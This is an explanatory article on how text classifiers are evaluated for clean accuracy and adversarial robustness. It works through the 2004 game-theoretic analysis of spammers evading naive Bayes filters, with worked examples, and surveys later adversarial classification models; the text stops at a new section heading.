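# Clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in text classification, from spam filters to language models

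## What clean accuracy measures and what it leaves out

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text to one of a fixed set of classes. Mail filters separate spam from legitimate mail, and other classifiers sort film reviews by whether the critic liked the film, or posts by whether they contain hate speech. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on a sample of ordinary texts. A classifier can score very well on that sample and still fail on most of the same texts once somebody edits them to deceive it, even if the edits are few and a human reader would put each text in its original class. Researchers call resistance to such edits adversarial robustness. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave an early example of a spam filter that missed 94 of 481 spam messages in their original form and all 481 once a simulated spammer could add up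 to 20 words to each.

### Training, testing and two kinds of error

Most text classifiers learn from a training set, a collection of texts whose classes are known. The developer keeps a separate test set to check the finished classifier on texts it did not learn from. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test texts that the classifier labels correctly. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) writes each test example as a pair (x, y), where x is a text and y its true label, and defines clean accuracy as the number of test pairs for which the model's output equals y, divided by the total number of test pairs.

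Clean accuracy counts all errors alike. For a spam filter, these are false positives, which are legitimate messages labeled spam, and false negatives, which are spam messages let through. If one class is much larger than the other, a high score may hide poor performance on the smaller one. In one of the mail collections that Dalvi and colleagues used, 2,412 of 2,893 messages were legitimate, so a filter that let everything through would have scored 83%. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a neural classifier of text messages reached 98.75% accuracy on clean data but caught only 92.96% of the spam. The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. A user can delete a spam message that gets through, but may never learn of a job offer that lands in the spam folder. Dalvi and colleagues therefore weighted a false positive 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as a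 false negative.

### Drift and adversaries

A test score is a guide to later performance only if later texts resemble the test texts. The usual assumption, which is a strong one, is that training, test and later texts are all drawn independently from the same probability distribution. If that holds, a modest test set is enough to estimate accuracy closely. For a filter that scores 95% on 1,000 test messages, the margin of sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points either way.

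The assumption that future texts will resemble the test set fails mildly when new products and new words appear and accuracy falls, a process known as concept drift. A developer can follow drift by retraining on recent texts, because the texts would have changed in the same way whichever classifier was running. Spammers, however, change their texts in response to the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that methods for concept drift allow the source of the data to change over time, but not in a way that depends on the classifier. Suppose a developer tests two candidate filters on last month's spam. Under drift, the comparison is fair, if slightly out of date. If spammers adapt, last month's spam contains edits aimed at last month's filter, and whichever candidate the developer installs will meet new edits aimed at that one, which no sample collected beforehand contains.

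Random testing is also a poor way to find rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately and can repeatedly send a text that hardly ever occurs in ordinary mail.

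### Measuring accuracy under attack

To measure a classifier's resistance to edits, one must first decide which edits count. Let A(x) be the set of all texts into which the attacker may turn x, including x itself, since the attacker may leave the text alone. Robust accuracy is the share of test texts for which the classifier gives the right label on every member of A(x). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of image classifiers, uses essentially this definition. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) spells out that an image misclassified before any attack cannot count towards robust accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore never exceeds clean accuracy.

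Accuracy under attack is the share of test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after one particular attack, meaning one definite procedure for choosing edits. The attack success rate looks only at the texts that the classifier first labelled correctly, and gives the share of them that the attack turns into errors. It follows that

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

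If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test texts correctly and an attack has a success rate of 80%, the attack makes 760 of the 950 correct predictions wrong and leaves 190 correct. Accuracy under attack is therefore 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. The 50 texts it misclassified before the attack still count as errors.

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can each mislead on their own. A second classifier with 70% clean accuracy has 17.5% robust accuracy under an attack that succeeds 75% of the time. That is lower than the first classifier's robust accuracy, although the attack overturned a smaller share of the second's correct answers. *RobustBlack* (2024) compares models by success rate for this reason, and notes that success rate and robust accuracy sum to one only for a model with 100% clean accuracy. In spam filtering, overall accuracy under attack can also mislead. The attacker edits only spam,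 so for a legitimate message A(x) contains only x, and the legitimate majority keeps the overall score high. On the collection with 2,412 legitimate messages, accuracy under attack could stay near 83% even if every spam message got through. The informative figure is the share of spam that the filter still catches.

Papers define these measures differently. *TextDecepter* (2020) uses "attack success rate" for the difference between accuracy before and after the attack, which in the invented case would be 76 points instead of 80%. *GenFighter* (2024) divides the number of successful attacks by the number of texts attempted, so the result depends on whether the attack skips texts the classifier already misclassified. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) uses "robust accuracy" for a score on one set of altered texts, which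 is a much weaker standard than correctness on every allowed text.

All these measures assume that y is still the right label after the edit. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) sets out three definitions of an adversarial example, which disagree when an edit changes the true class. Suppose an attacker deletes "not" from the review "not a good film", and the classifier's answer changes from unfavourable to favourable. The attack succeeds under the "prediction change" definition because the output changed, and under the "corrupted instance" definition because the output no longer matches the true class of the original. It fails under the "error region" definition because "favourable" is the correct label for the new text. Very small changes to an input almost always preserve the true class, so the definitions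 nearly coincide. Changes to words preserve it less reliably. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) measured how often edits alter the true label and concluded that assuming an unchanged label is not justified.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Robust accuracy depends on every text in A(x), and there are usually far too many to try. An attacker who may add 20 different words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has about 4 × 10⁶¹ possible selections for a single message. A practical attack tries only a tiny fraction of them. Finding one that the classifier gets wrong proves that the classifier is not robust on that message, but if the attack finds none, a better attack might still succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that exact computation is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible beyond small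 cases) even for single-layer neural networks under the usual limits on changes to images, and that an unsuitable attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Certified methods prove for particular inputs that no allowed change can succeed, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, often far below the true value.

The text-message experiment in *Evasion Attacks* illustrates how little a weak attack shows about robustness. A fixed sequence of edits did not reliably get spam past the classifier. In one message that the classifier had originally missed, character substitutions raised the estimated probability of spam from nearly 0 to nearly 1. The paper treats the experiment as a sensitivity test, not a strong demonstration of evasion. The results also don't show that a spammer who searched for working edits would fail.

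Combining the results of several attacks text by text gives a tighter bound. Suppose that a classifier labels 1,000 texts correctly, that one attack fools it on 400 of them and that another fools it on a different 400. Each attack alone leaves 60% of these texts correctly labelled, but an attacker who can use either leaves only 20%. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommends this kind of combination and calls it "attack bundling". He warns that the common practice of reporting only the worst single attack can understate the true error rate by an amount that approaches 100% as the number of attacks grows. The bundled figure is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) likewise describes accuracy under its adaptive attack, which is designed against the defence being tested, as an upper bound.

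### Naive Bayes and a worked example

For some classifiers the worst edit is easy to find. One of them is naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the early 2000s. It estimates from the training set how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, and it treats the words of a message as independent pieces of evidence, which is the "naive" part. Bayes' rule then reduces to a sum. Each word has a weight, its log-odds:

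weight = ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ].

The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, adds the logarithm of the ratio of spam to legitimate mail in the training set, and labels the message spam if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the penalty for each kind of error. In the mildest setting that Dalvi and colleagues used, the filter gains 1 for each correct label, loses 1 for a missed spam and loses 10 for a false positive. It should then label a message spam only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5, so the threshold is the natural logarithm of 5.5, or 1.70.

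The following frequencies are invented.

| Word | Share of spam with the word | Share of legitimate mail with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 40% | 5% | +2.08 |
| winner | 12% | 2% | +1.79 |
| meeting | 2% | 12% | −1.79 |
| thesis | 1% | 7% | −1.95 |

Let spam and legitimate mail be equally common, so that the extra term is zero. A message with the words "free" and "winner" scores 3.87, which corresponds to odds of 48 to 1, and the filter labels it spam. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score falls to 2.08, still above the threshold. "Thesis" alone would not be enough either, since it leaves 1.93. With both words the score falls to 0.13, and the filter labels the message legitimate. The offer is still there, word for word. (Some versions of naive Bayes also give weight to the absence of a word, which alters the numbers but not the mechanism.)

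"Meeting" and "thesis" are good words, which the filter treats as signs of legitimate mail. Because the score is a plain sum, an attacker who can only add words, each counting equally toward the limit, does best by adding those that lower the score most. The attacker doesn't need to search through 10⁶¹ combinations, and the accuracy that remains after this attack is exactly the robust accuracy. Good words can also defeat a filter by accident. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), an essay that helped start the wave of statistical filters, shows a spam message that got through Graham's own filter because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and "tcl", names of programming languages that were common in his mail.

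### Threat models

The filter in the example still catches the message if the attacker can add only one word from the table, but misses it if the limit is two. A robustness figure therefore means little without a threat model, which is a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could replace the whole text.

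A spammer wants the filter to make only one kind of error, labeling spam as legitimate. The attack budget is the limit on what the attacker may change or spend. For images it is usually a distance between the original picture and the altered one; for texts it may be a number of added words, replaced words or altered characters. Dalvi and colleagues derived their budget from economics. Their simulated spammer earned 20 units for each spam delivered and paid one unit per added word, which put the limit at 20 words. A larger budget enlarges A(x), so robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same.

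*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out the current terms for how much an attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the system fully, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the answers, which may be scores or bare labels. Grey-box attackers fall in between. A spammer's usual position is closer to the black-box case. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless advise testing against white-box attackers, because a defender cannot count on keeping a method secret, and because a classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less. Withstanding a less informed attacker does not guarantee that a classifier will withstand a fully informed one. All of this concerns evasion, in which an attacker edits the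 texts that a finished classifier will read. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning.

### Mail filters before 2004

Programmers who set out to filter spam in those years usually began with hand-written rules. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in Graham's collection with 1.2% false positives, but he found the last few per cent very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more innocent mail. SpamAssassin, a rule-based filter, scored each message on such features, and many systems added a whitelist of senders whose mail was not checked. Graham's statistical filter learned word probabilities from about 4,000 spam and 4,000 legitimate messages. By his own count, on his own mail, it missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 with no false positives. He told USENIX, a computing association, that he had not invented the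 idea, only a variant that worked well and was easy to implement. In a later essay he counted more than 30 statistical filters, including Apple's and MSN's, and most of the new open-source ones used naive Bayes. In 2002 he had already asked how well spammers could get past a filter if they knew exactly how it worked. He argued that a filter trained on each user's own mail would be hard to tune against, which is plausible because the spammer cannot see that mail. He also argued that spammers would have to make their messages indistinguishable from the recipient's ordinary mail, which would leave little room for a sales pitch. But he overlooked that a filter which adds up word weights can pass a message containing a full sales pitch if the message also contains enough words typical of legitimate mail. Dalvi and colleagues reported that by 2004 spammers had learned to insert innocent words and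 to break up suspicious ones with stray punctuation.

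## The 2004 analysis of spam filtering as a game

Graham had relied on experience to answer the question of how a fully informed spammer would fare. Dalvi and colleagues analyzed the question mathematically, treating spam filtering as a game between a defender, who builds the filter, and a spammer, who edits messages to get past it. They derived the spammer's best edits against a naive Bayes filter, then the best filter against a spammer who makes exactly those edits, and tested both on two collections of email.

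### The players and their payoffs

In the game, a message is a list of features. For example, there could be one feature for each word in the vocabulary, with the value 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. The defender chooses a function C that labels every possible message. The spammer chooses a function A that turns each spam message x into A(x), which may be x itself. Legitimate mail reaches the filter unedited.

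Each player has a table of payoffs. U_C(c, y) is the defender's gain from giving the label c to a message of true class y, positive for a correct label and negative for an error. U_A(c, y) is the corresponding gain for the spammer, who profits only when spam gets the label "legitimate". The spammer also pays W(x, x′) for turning x into x′, which is the sum of the costs of the separate changes, and the defender pays for every feature that the filter measures. Each player wants the highest average over all mail:

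defender: average of U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of the features measured

spammer: average of U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))

Checking an e-mail for a word takes almost no effort, so the spam experiments did not test the effect of measurement costs. These costs would matter in the paper's other examples, such as counter-terrorism, where collecting one more fact about a person can require staff and expensive equipment.

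The two averages are not exact opposites, because a false positive hurts the defender without helping the spammer, and the spammer's editing costs don't benefit the defender. This is more realistic than a model in which the attacker only wants to do as much harm as possible, since a real spammer won't edit a message so much that it no longer sells the product.

### Why the analysis stops at one move each

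The usual way to solve such a game is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues state a theorem that one always exists in a restricted version of the game, where the spammer either can turn a given message into another, giving up one unit of payoff, or cannot. But calculating the equilibrium requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player has.

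The general game has too many strategies for equilibria to be computed in practice. A three-word vocabulary allows 2³ = 8 possible messages and 2⁸ = 256 possible filters, since a filter may label each message either way. A ten-word vocabulary allows 1,024 messages and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ filters. The best general algorithms for finding equilibria can take time exponential in the number of strategies, so even the ten-word game is infeasible to solve. Dalvi and colleagues also raised a problem that faster computers would not fix. An equilibrium strategy is right against an opponent who also plays optimally, but the theory does not cover how to play against one who does not.

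"Adversarial Classification" models spam filtering as a short sequence of moves instead of solving for an equilibrium. The defender first trains an ordinary filter without accounting for the spammer's response. The spammer then edits each message optimally against that filter. Finally, the defender installs the filter that performs best against those edits. The analysis assumes that both players know each other's payoffs and costs, and that nobody has tampered with the training mail. It also assumes that the spammer knows every weight in the first filter and believes it is still running, while the defender believes that the spammer edits optimally.

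### The cheapest disguise

The gap is the amount by which a spam message's naive Bayes score exceeds the threshold. In the earlier example with the words "free" and "winner", the score was 3.87 and the threshold 1.70, so the gap was 2.17. Every edit has a cost and a gain, which is the amount by which it lowers the score. The spammer wants the lowest-cost set of edits whose gains add up to at least the gap.

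This is an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Let d(i, v) be 1 if the spammer changes feature i to the value v, and 0 otherwise. The problem is to

minimise the sum of cost(i, v) × d(i, v),

subject to: the sum of gain(i, v) × d(i, v) ≥ gap,

with at most one new value for each feature. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage of the message. The spammer uses it only if it costs less than a delivered message earns over a blocked one, and otherwise sends the message unchanged.

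If all edits cost the same, the spammer can make the edits with the largest gains first, as before. That rule can fail when costs differ. Suppose the gap is 4 and the spammer can add three words.

| Word | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 0.4 |

Taking the largest gain first means adding A, at a cost of 0.9, but adding B and C closes the same gap for 0.7. Sorting the words by gain per unit of cost would find B and C here, but that rule can also fail. If A cost 0.65, the rule would pick B and then A, for a total of 0.95, when A alone would be enough. Finding the lowest-cost set of words is an NP-hard form of the knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag of limited size with the most valuable selection of objects.

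Dynamic programming gets around the difficulty by solving every smaller version of the problem once and storing the answers. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least w using only the first i words. The spammer either skips word i or adds it, so

F(i, w) = the smaller of F(i − 1, w) and cost(i) + F(i − 1, w − gain(i)).

A reduction of zero or less has a cost of zero, and a positive reduction is impossible when no words are available. These are the stored answers for the three words above.

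| Words available | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A, B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A, B, C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last entry is 0.7, which is 0.4 for C plus 0.3, the lowest total that closes the remaining gap of 2. This is less than 0.9, the lowest total without C. Tracing the choices back gives B and C.

Dalvi and colleagues round the log-odds to a grid so that gains and gaps are whole numbers and the table has finitely many columns. A finer grid gives a more exact answer but a wider table. The work grows in proportion to the width of the gap times the number of available edits, while the work of searching through all selections doubles with each new word. Two shortcuts reduce the work further. If no edit has a gain per unit of cost as high as the gap divided by the spammer's profit, any disguise would cost more than the profit,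 and the program can skip the message. With a gap of 50 and a profit of 20, for example, at least one edit must gain 2.5 or more per unit of cost. And if a feature has several possible new values at the same cost, the program needs to check only the one with the largest gain.

### A filter that allows for the disguise

The defender's reply starts from the observation that editing changes just one of the quantities in Bayes' rule. The share of spam in the mail stays the same, and so does the frequency of each message among legitimate mail. The only thing that changes is how often a given message x′ turns up among spam. Its new probability is the sum of the old probabilities of all spam messages that the spammer would turn into x′:

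P_A(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over all x with A(x) = x′.

The sum includes the message x′ itself if the spammer would send it unedited, either because the first filter already lets it through or because no disguise would be worthwhile.

The invented word frequencies used earlier show how large the effect can be. Suppose a message arrives with "free", "winner", "meeting" and "thesis", and the spammer can add at least two words. The calculation needs the probability of whole messages, so it also counts absent words. The first filter would label three shorter messages spam, and turning each into this message is the way to get it past the filter with the fewest added words.

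| Original spam message | Probability among spam |
|---|---|
| free, winner | 4.657% |
| free, winner, meeting | 0.095% |
| free, winner, thesis | 0.047% |
| all four words, unedited | 0.001% |
| Total | 4.800% |

The probability that a legitimate message contains all four words is 0.00084%. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the first filter calculates the odds of spam as 1.14 to 1, well below the 5.5 to 1 it requires. The new calculation gives odds of about 5,700 to 1. Adding the good words no longer helps the spammer, because the new calculation accounts for spammers adding them to messages that contain "free" and "winner".

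With thousands of words the number of possible originals can be enormous, and Dalvi and colleagues proved two facts that make the sum manageable. A cheapest disguise contains no wasted edits, so undoing any one of them must bring the message back over the threshold. And if x′ is the cheapest disguise of some message, it is also the cheapest disguise of any version that already contains part of the edits. The program can therefore undo one edit at a time and add up the results, which gives a lower bound on the sum. In the example the lower bound already gives odds of 170 to 1. Dalvi and colleagues used this bound in their experiments and report that it worked well. (Anyone who implements the method should note that the printed pseudocode for the final decision has the payoff for a missed spam where the definition requires the payoff for a false positive.)

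### The experiment

Dalvi and colleagues used two email collections. Ling-Spam holds 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. Email-Data holds 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs and 789 spam messages. They used ten-fold cross-validation, testing a filter on each tenth of a collection after training it on the rest. The spammer earned 20 units for each spam message delivered, and what the spammer could do varied across three scenarios.

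In the add-words scenario, described earlier, the spammer could add up to 20 words, breaking even at exactly 20, but left the original message unchanged. In the add-length scenario, longer words counted for more, at 0.1 units a character, which allowed 200 characters. In the synonym scenario, the spammer could not add anything but could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and each replacement counted as one unit.

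The following results are for Ling-Spam with the lowest false-positive penalty, 10 units. The counts come from the paper, and the percentages are calculated from those counts. Spam recall is the share of spam that the filter catches.

| Filter and mail | Missed spam | False positives | Accuracy | Spam recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unedited mail | 94 | 2 | 96.7% | 80.5% |
| Ordinary filter, added words | 481 | 2 | 83.3% | 0% |
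| Ordinary filter, added length | 477 | 2 | 83.4% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary filter, synonyms | 408 | 2 | 85.8% | 15.2% |
| Aware filter, added words | 93 | 0 | 96.8% | 80.7% |
| Aware filter, added length | 94 | 0 | 96.8% | 80.5% |
| Aware filter, synonyms | 164 | 1 | 94.3% | 65.9% |

At 83.3% accuracy, the filter catches no spam and blocks two legitimate messages, so it does slightly worse than no filter, which would score 83.4%. Accuracy stays high because most messages are legitimate and the attack doesn't change them. The attack success rate measures the attack's effect better. Of the 387 spam messages the ordinary filter caught before the attack, added words got all of them through and synonyms got 314 through, or 81%.

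Class balance affects the paper's own measure, average utility, in the same way. The maximum is 1, and a filter that misses all spam but makes no other error still scores 0.67 on Ling-Spam. On Email-Data, where spam is the majority, such a filter scores −0.10, and Dalvi and colleagues found negative utility for the ordinary filter there.

The aware filter looks even better with higher penalties, but part of this advantage is uncertain. With a penalty of 1,000 and added words, the counts imply an average utility of 0.89 for the aware filter and 0.32 for the ordinary one. More than half of that difference, 0.35, comes from a single legitimate message that the ordinary filter blocked, and one message out of 2,412 is weak evidence about the rate of false positives. The difference in missed spam is much more reliable, since the aware filter missed 164 spam messages and the ordinary one missed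 481.

The aware filter had more trouble with synonyms than with added words. A likely reason is that padding leaves the suspicious words in place, where a filter that discounts the padding can still find them, while a synonym removes them. The synonym scenario also raises a doubt about the attack itself. The model charges one unit for any listed synonym and does not check whether it fits the sentence. WordNet lists "complimentary" as a synonym of "free", but also "liberate", and a spammer who offered liberate watches would sell few. (Later attacks on neural classifiers met the same difficulty with synonyms.)

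Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data, to imitate ordinary drift. Both did only marginally worse than when trained on Email-Data. Computing the attack and the defence took under 5 milliseconds a message in most cases, but the attack took around 500 milliseconds when the penalty for changes depended on word length and greedy selection no longer worked.

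### Dependence on the assumed opponent

The attack results show by example that a spammer who knows the filter's weights can defeat it on every message with at most 20 words. The spammer was simulated, but the program found the words, so such edits exist. Whether real spammers could find them remains open, because they do not have the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek criticised the assumption of perfect knowledge for that reason a year later. Dalvi and colleagues themselves thought the assumption unlikely to hold in practice, though they expected each side to be able to make a rough guess about the other.

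The simulated spammer is a serious limitation in the test of the defence. The aware filter was tested against only one opponent, the one its formula assumes. That opponent targets the old filter and does not know it has been replaced. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) point out in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* that this assumption simplifies the game by leaving out any response to the aware filter. The 93 missed messages therefore measure accuracy under a single, non-adaptive attack.

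A spammer could work out from the formula how to defeat the aware filter with one superfluous word, at a cost of one unit. Suppose the word "seminar" has the same frequencies as "meeting", and the spammer adds "meeting", "thesis" and "seminar" to the message with "free" and "winner". Undoing any single edit leaves a message that the old filter would still pass, so the padded message is not the lowest-cost disguise of any other message. The sum over possible originals then has only one term, the message itself. The aware filter therefore gives it the same odds as the old one, roughly 0.19 to 1, and lets it through.

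A spammer can also get past the aware filter by leaving a message unaltered. The filter assumes that a spammer would never send a message with just "free" and "winner", since an easy disguise was available. The formula therefore gives that message zero probability among spam, and the filter passes it. This is also why the aware filter produced almost no false positives. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so the filter can safely pass legitimate messages that look like unaltered spam. All 387 spam messages that the ordinary filter caught could be disguised within the 20-word budget, so the aware filter, as defined, would have passed all of them if they had been sent unedited. The paper doesn't report the aware filter's clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on unedited mail, but the formula implies that it would be poor.

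A defender could fix this by allowing for both spammers who edit their messages and spammers who do not. The paper's future work includes handling several opponents at once, handling opponents who play badly, and finding the spammer's best reply to the aware filter. The paper describes its analysis as a first step, and its derivation of the attack has held up better than its defence.

### The repeated game

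Dalvi and colleagues also tried a longer contest, using the add-words scenario on Ling-Spam. After each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's labels and designed the next round's edits to fool that model. The defender then applied the aware method to the same model. The contest never stabilized, and the defender's utility alternated between two values from round to round.

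The cycle continues because each model is trained only on the latest round of mail. Suppose "meeting" and "thesis" are the best good words in the first round. The spammer adds them to every message, so a model trained on that round's mail no longer treats them as signs of legitimate mail. In the second round the spammer switches to other words, such as "syntax" and "conference". "Meeting" and "thesis" again occur mostly in legitimate messages, so the next model counts them as good words, and in the third round the spammer returns to them. If a filter were trained on several rounds together, its training data would include spam containing both pairs of words.

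The aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the repeated game only partly answers the objection about adaptive spammers. The spammer now reacts to the current filter, but only through a naive Bayes copy of it. Dalvi and colleagues justify using the copy by showing that it performs about as well as the filter. However, two filters with similar scores can have different weaknesses, and a spammer who computes an attack on the copy will not look for the extra word that defeats the original.

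*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, gives a more general reason to expect cycles. Most instances of their game have no equilibrium in which both players stick to one fixed choice. The attacker switches to whatever a fixed filter misses, and the defender then changes the filter to catch the new attack. A stable outcome requires both players to choose at random, with the right probabilities. The filters of 2004 made no random choices, so the alternation is roughly what one would expect.

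### Later models and the order of moves

Later researchers returned to the equilibrium that Dalvi and colleagues had set aside. They made it tractable by restricting the players' choices, and they disagreed about who moves first.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues model the conflict as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The attacker chooses how to transform all bad items, and the defender then retrains the classifier. The attacker foresees the retraining and picks the transformation that will leave the most profit after it. In one example, malicious software sends spam from infected computers, and a detector raises an alarm when a machine sends too many messages. The attacker can evade it by sending fewer, but each reduction costs money. The defender can lower the limit, but below some point too many uninfected machines trigger the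 alarm. Both sides eventually settle on a number that neither wants to change.

The error rate at that point is a better guide to long-run performance than a test on today's data. In one simulation, good and bad items had bell-shaped distributions that hardly overlapped, and the initial error was 0.22%. Once the attacker could shift the bad items with little penalty, even the best possible classifier let many of them through. Raising the attacker's penalty per unit of change pushed the error back down towards its starting value. A feature that separates the classes well today can therefore become worthless if it is easy to fake, so a weaker feature that is hard to fake can be the better choice. A defender may also be able to influence the attack budget instead of treating it as fixed. A lender, for example, can make home ownership harder to fake by demanding proof of it.

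Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, objected to the order of moves. If the attacker reveals the transformation first, the defender faces an ordinary learning problem, which hardly captures the difficulty. They instead had the defender move first by putting a filter into service, which the spammer then probes and responds to. This is closer to how mail filters work, though it again supposes a spammer who may be fully informed. The defender must then find the filter that makes the fewest errors after the spammer's best response to it. Nested problems of this type are NP-hard even in their simplest form. Brückner and Scheffer made theirs solvable by letting the spammer move a message to any point in a continuous feature space, with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. Some of those points may correspond to no actual text.

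In a third version, neither side sees the other's move. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives conditions under which such a game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Uniqueness matters because two players who aim at different equilibria can both end up arbitrarily badly off. Brückner and Scheffer had published a theorem on this in 2009, but Kanzow found a flaw in its proof, and the three replaced it. In the simplest case, their condition is that the weight on keeping the filter simple, multiplied by the weight on the spammer's penalty for editing messages, must be at least 1. Roughly, the equilibrium is unique if neither side can react too strongly to the other.

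Their experiments include a test of the game-based filter on unedited mail, which Dalvi and colleagues had left out. Results are given as F-measures, which combine the share of flagged messages that are really spam with the share of spam caught, and run from 0 to 1. On mail from an e-mail provider, ordinary logistic regression (a standard classifier that, like naive Bayes, adds up weights) scored 0.957 on unedited messages and 0.912 against a spammer playing the equilibrium. The game-based version scored 0.924 and 0.925. Its loss of 0.033 on unedited mail outweighs its gain of 0.013 under attack unless attacks are common. On a collection from public mailing lists, it lost only 0.003 on unedited mail and gained 0.018 under attack.

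Both papers also tested their filters without a simulated spammer, on real mail that arrived after the training messages, some of it years later. The researchers trained each filter on 400 early messages and compared the filters on 20 successive batches from each of four collections. The equilibrium version of logistic regression was significantly better than the ordinary one in 59 of the 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The version in which the defender leads was significantly better in 57 and significantly worse in 5. The advantage was small on a collection that covered only a few months, and it shrank as the training set grew. These results are some of the best evidence that modelling the spammer helps in practice. But the spammers who sent the archived mail were facing the filters of their own day and had never tried to get past the ones in the experiment. The comparison therefore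 measures how well a filter copes with years of change in spam, part of which was a response to other filters.

These tests also exposed a practical problem with assuming perfect information. To use the simultaneous game, a defender must assign a value to the spammer's editing costs. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate this value from recent mail they had held back, but changing it barely affected performance on that mail, while it clearly affected performance on later mail. They therefore could not use recent mail to find the right value.

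### Random filters and uncertain opponents

Dritsoula and colleagues dropped the restriction to one family of classifiers and let the defender choose at random among all possible ones. They found that the defender loses nothing by using only classifiers that raise an alarm when the attacker's reward from an item exceeds some threshold. With N possible attacks, this reduces the number of classifiers to consider from 2^N to N + 1. The defender chooses among them with probabilities that make the attacker indifferent among the attacks in use. If two of these attacks earn 10 and 6 units, and detection reduces the attacker's payoff by 20, the defender must catch the first more often by (10 − 6) / 20, or 20 percentage points. The attacker mostly imitates the most profitable forms of normal behaviour.

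Their model does not fit spam filtering, as they say, because it assumes the attacker keeps the reward even when detected. That is true of an app that steals data before the store removes it, but a blocked spam message earns nothing because nobody reads it.

Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, challenged the assumption, shared by all these models, that each side knows the other's payoffs. They kept the formula for the aware filter, but instead of counting each possible original in full or leaving it out, they weighted it by the chance that the spammer would turn it into the message at hand. To estimate that chance, the defender sets a range of plausible values for the spammer's profit, costs and beliefs, draws 1,000 combinations at random, works out the best attack for each, and counts how often that attack produces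 the message.

The first tests used 4,601 e-mails described by 54 words, and a simulated spammer who could add one word. When the spammer behaved as expected, the new method and the conventional game solution did about equally well. As the spammer's beliefs moved away from the assumed ones, the conventional solution got worse, while the new method's accuracy stayed above 87% throughout. A defender who overstated the uncertainty about a predictable spammer also lost accuracy.

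Naveiro and colleagues also returned to Ling-Spam, this time with two added words. Naive Bayes missed all of the attacked spam, as it had in 2004 with a budget ten times as large, and had an accuracy of 80%. The new filter missed 5.7% and had an accuracy of 95.8%. On a collection of mail from the energy company Enron, naive Bayes also missed all of the attacked spam, and the new filter missed 30.5%.

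The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. The number of possible originals grows roughly as the vocabulary size raised to the number of added words, so an exact calculation for 20 words is infeasible, and the experiments go no further than two added words. The spammers were again simulated, with beliefs that varied around the defender's guess. As in 2004, the low rate of false positives comes partly from the expectation that spammers hardly ever send a message unedited. Because the weights are now probabilities, a defender can weaken that expectation, but someone still has to decide how much unedited spam to expect.

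## Attacks that learn a mail filter's good words

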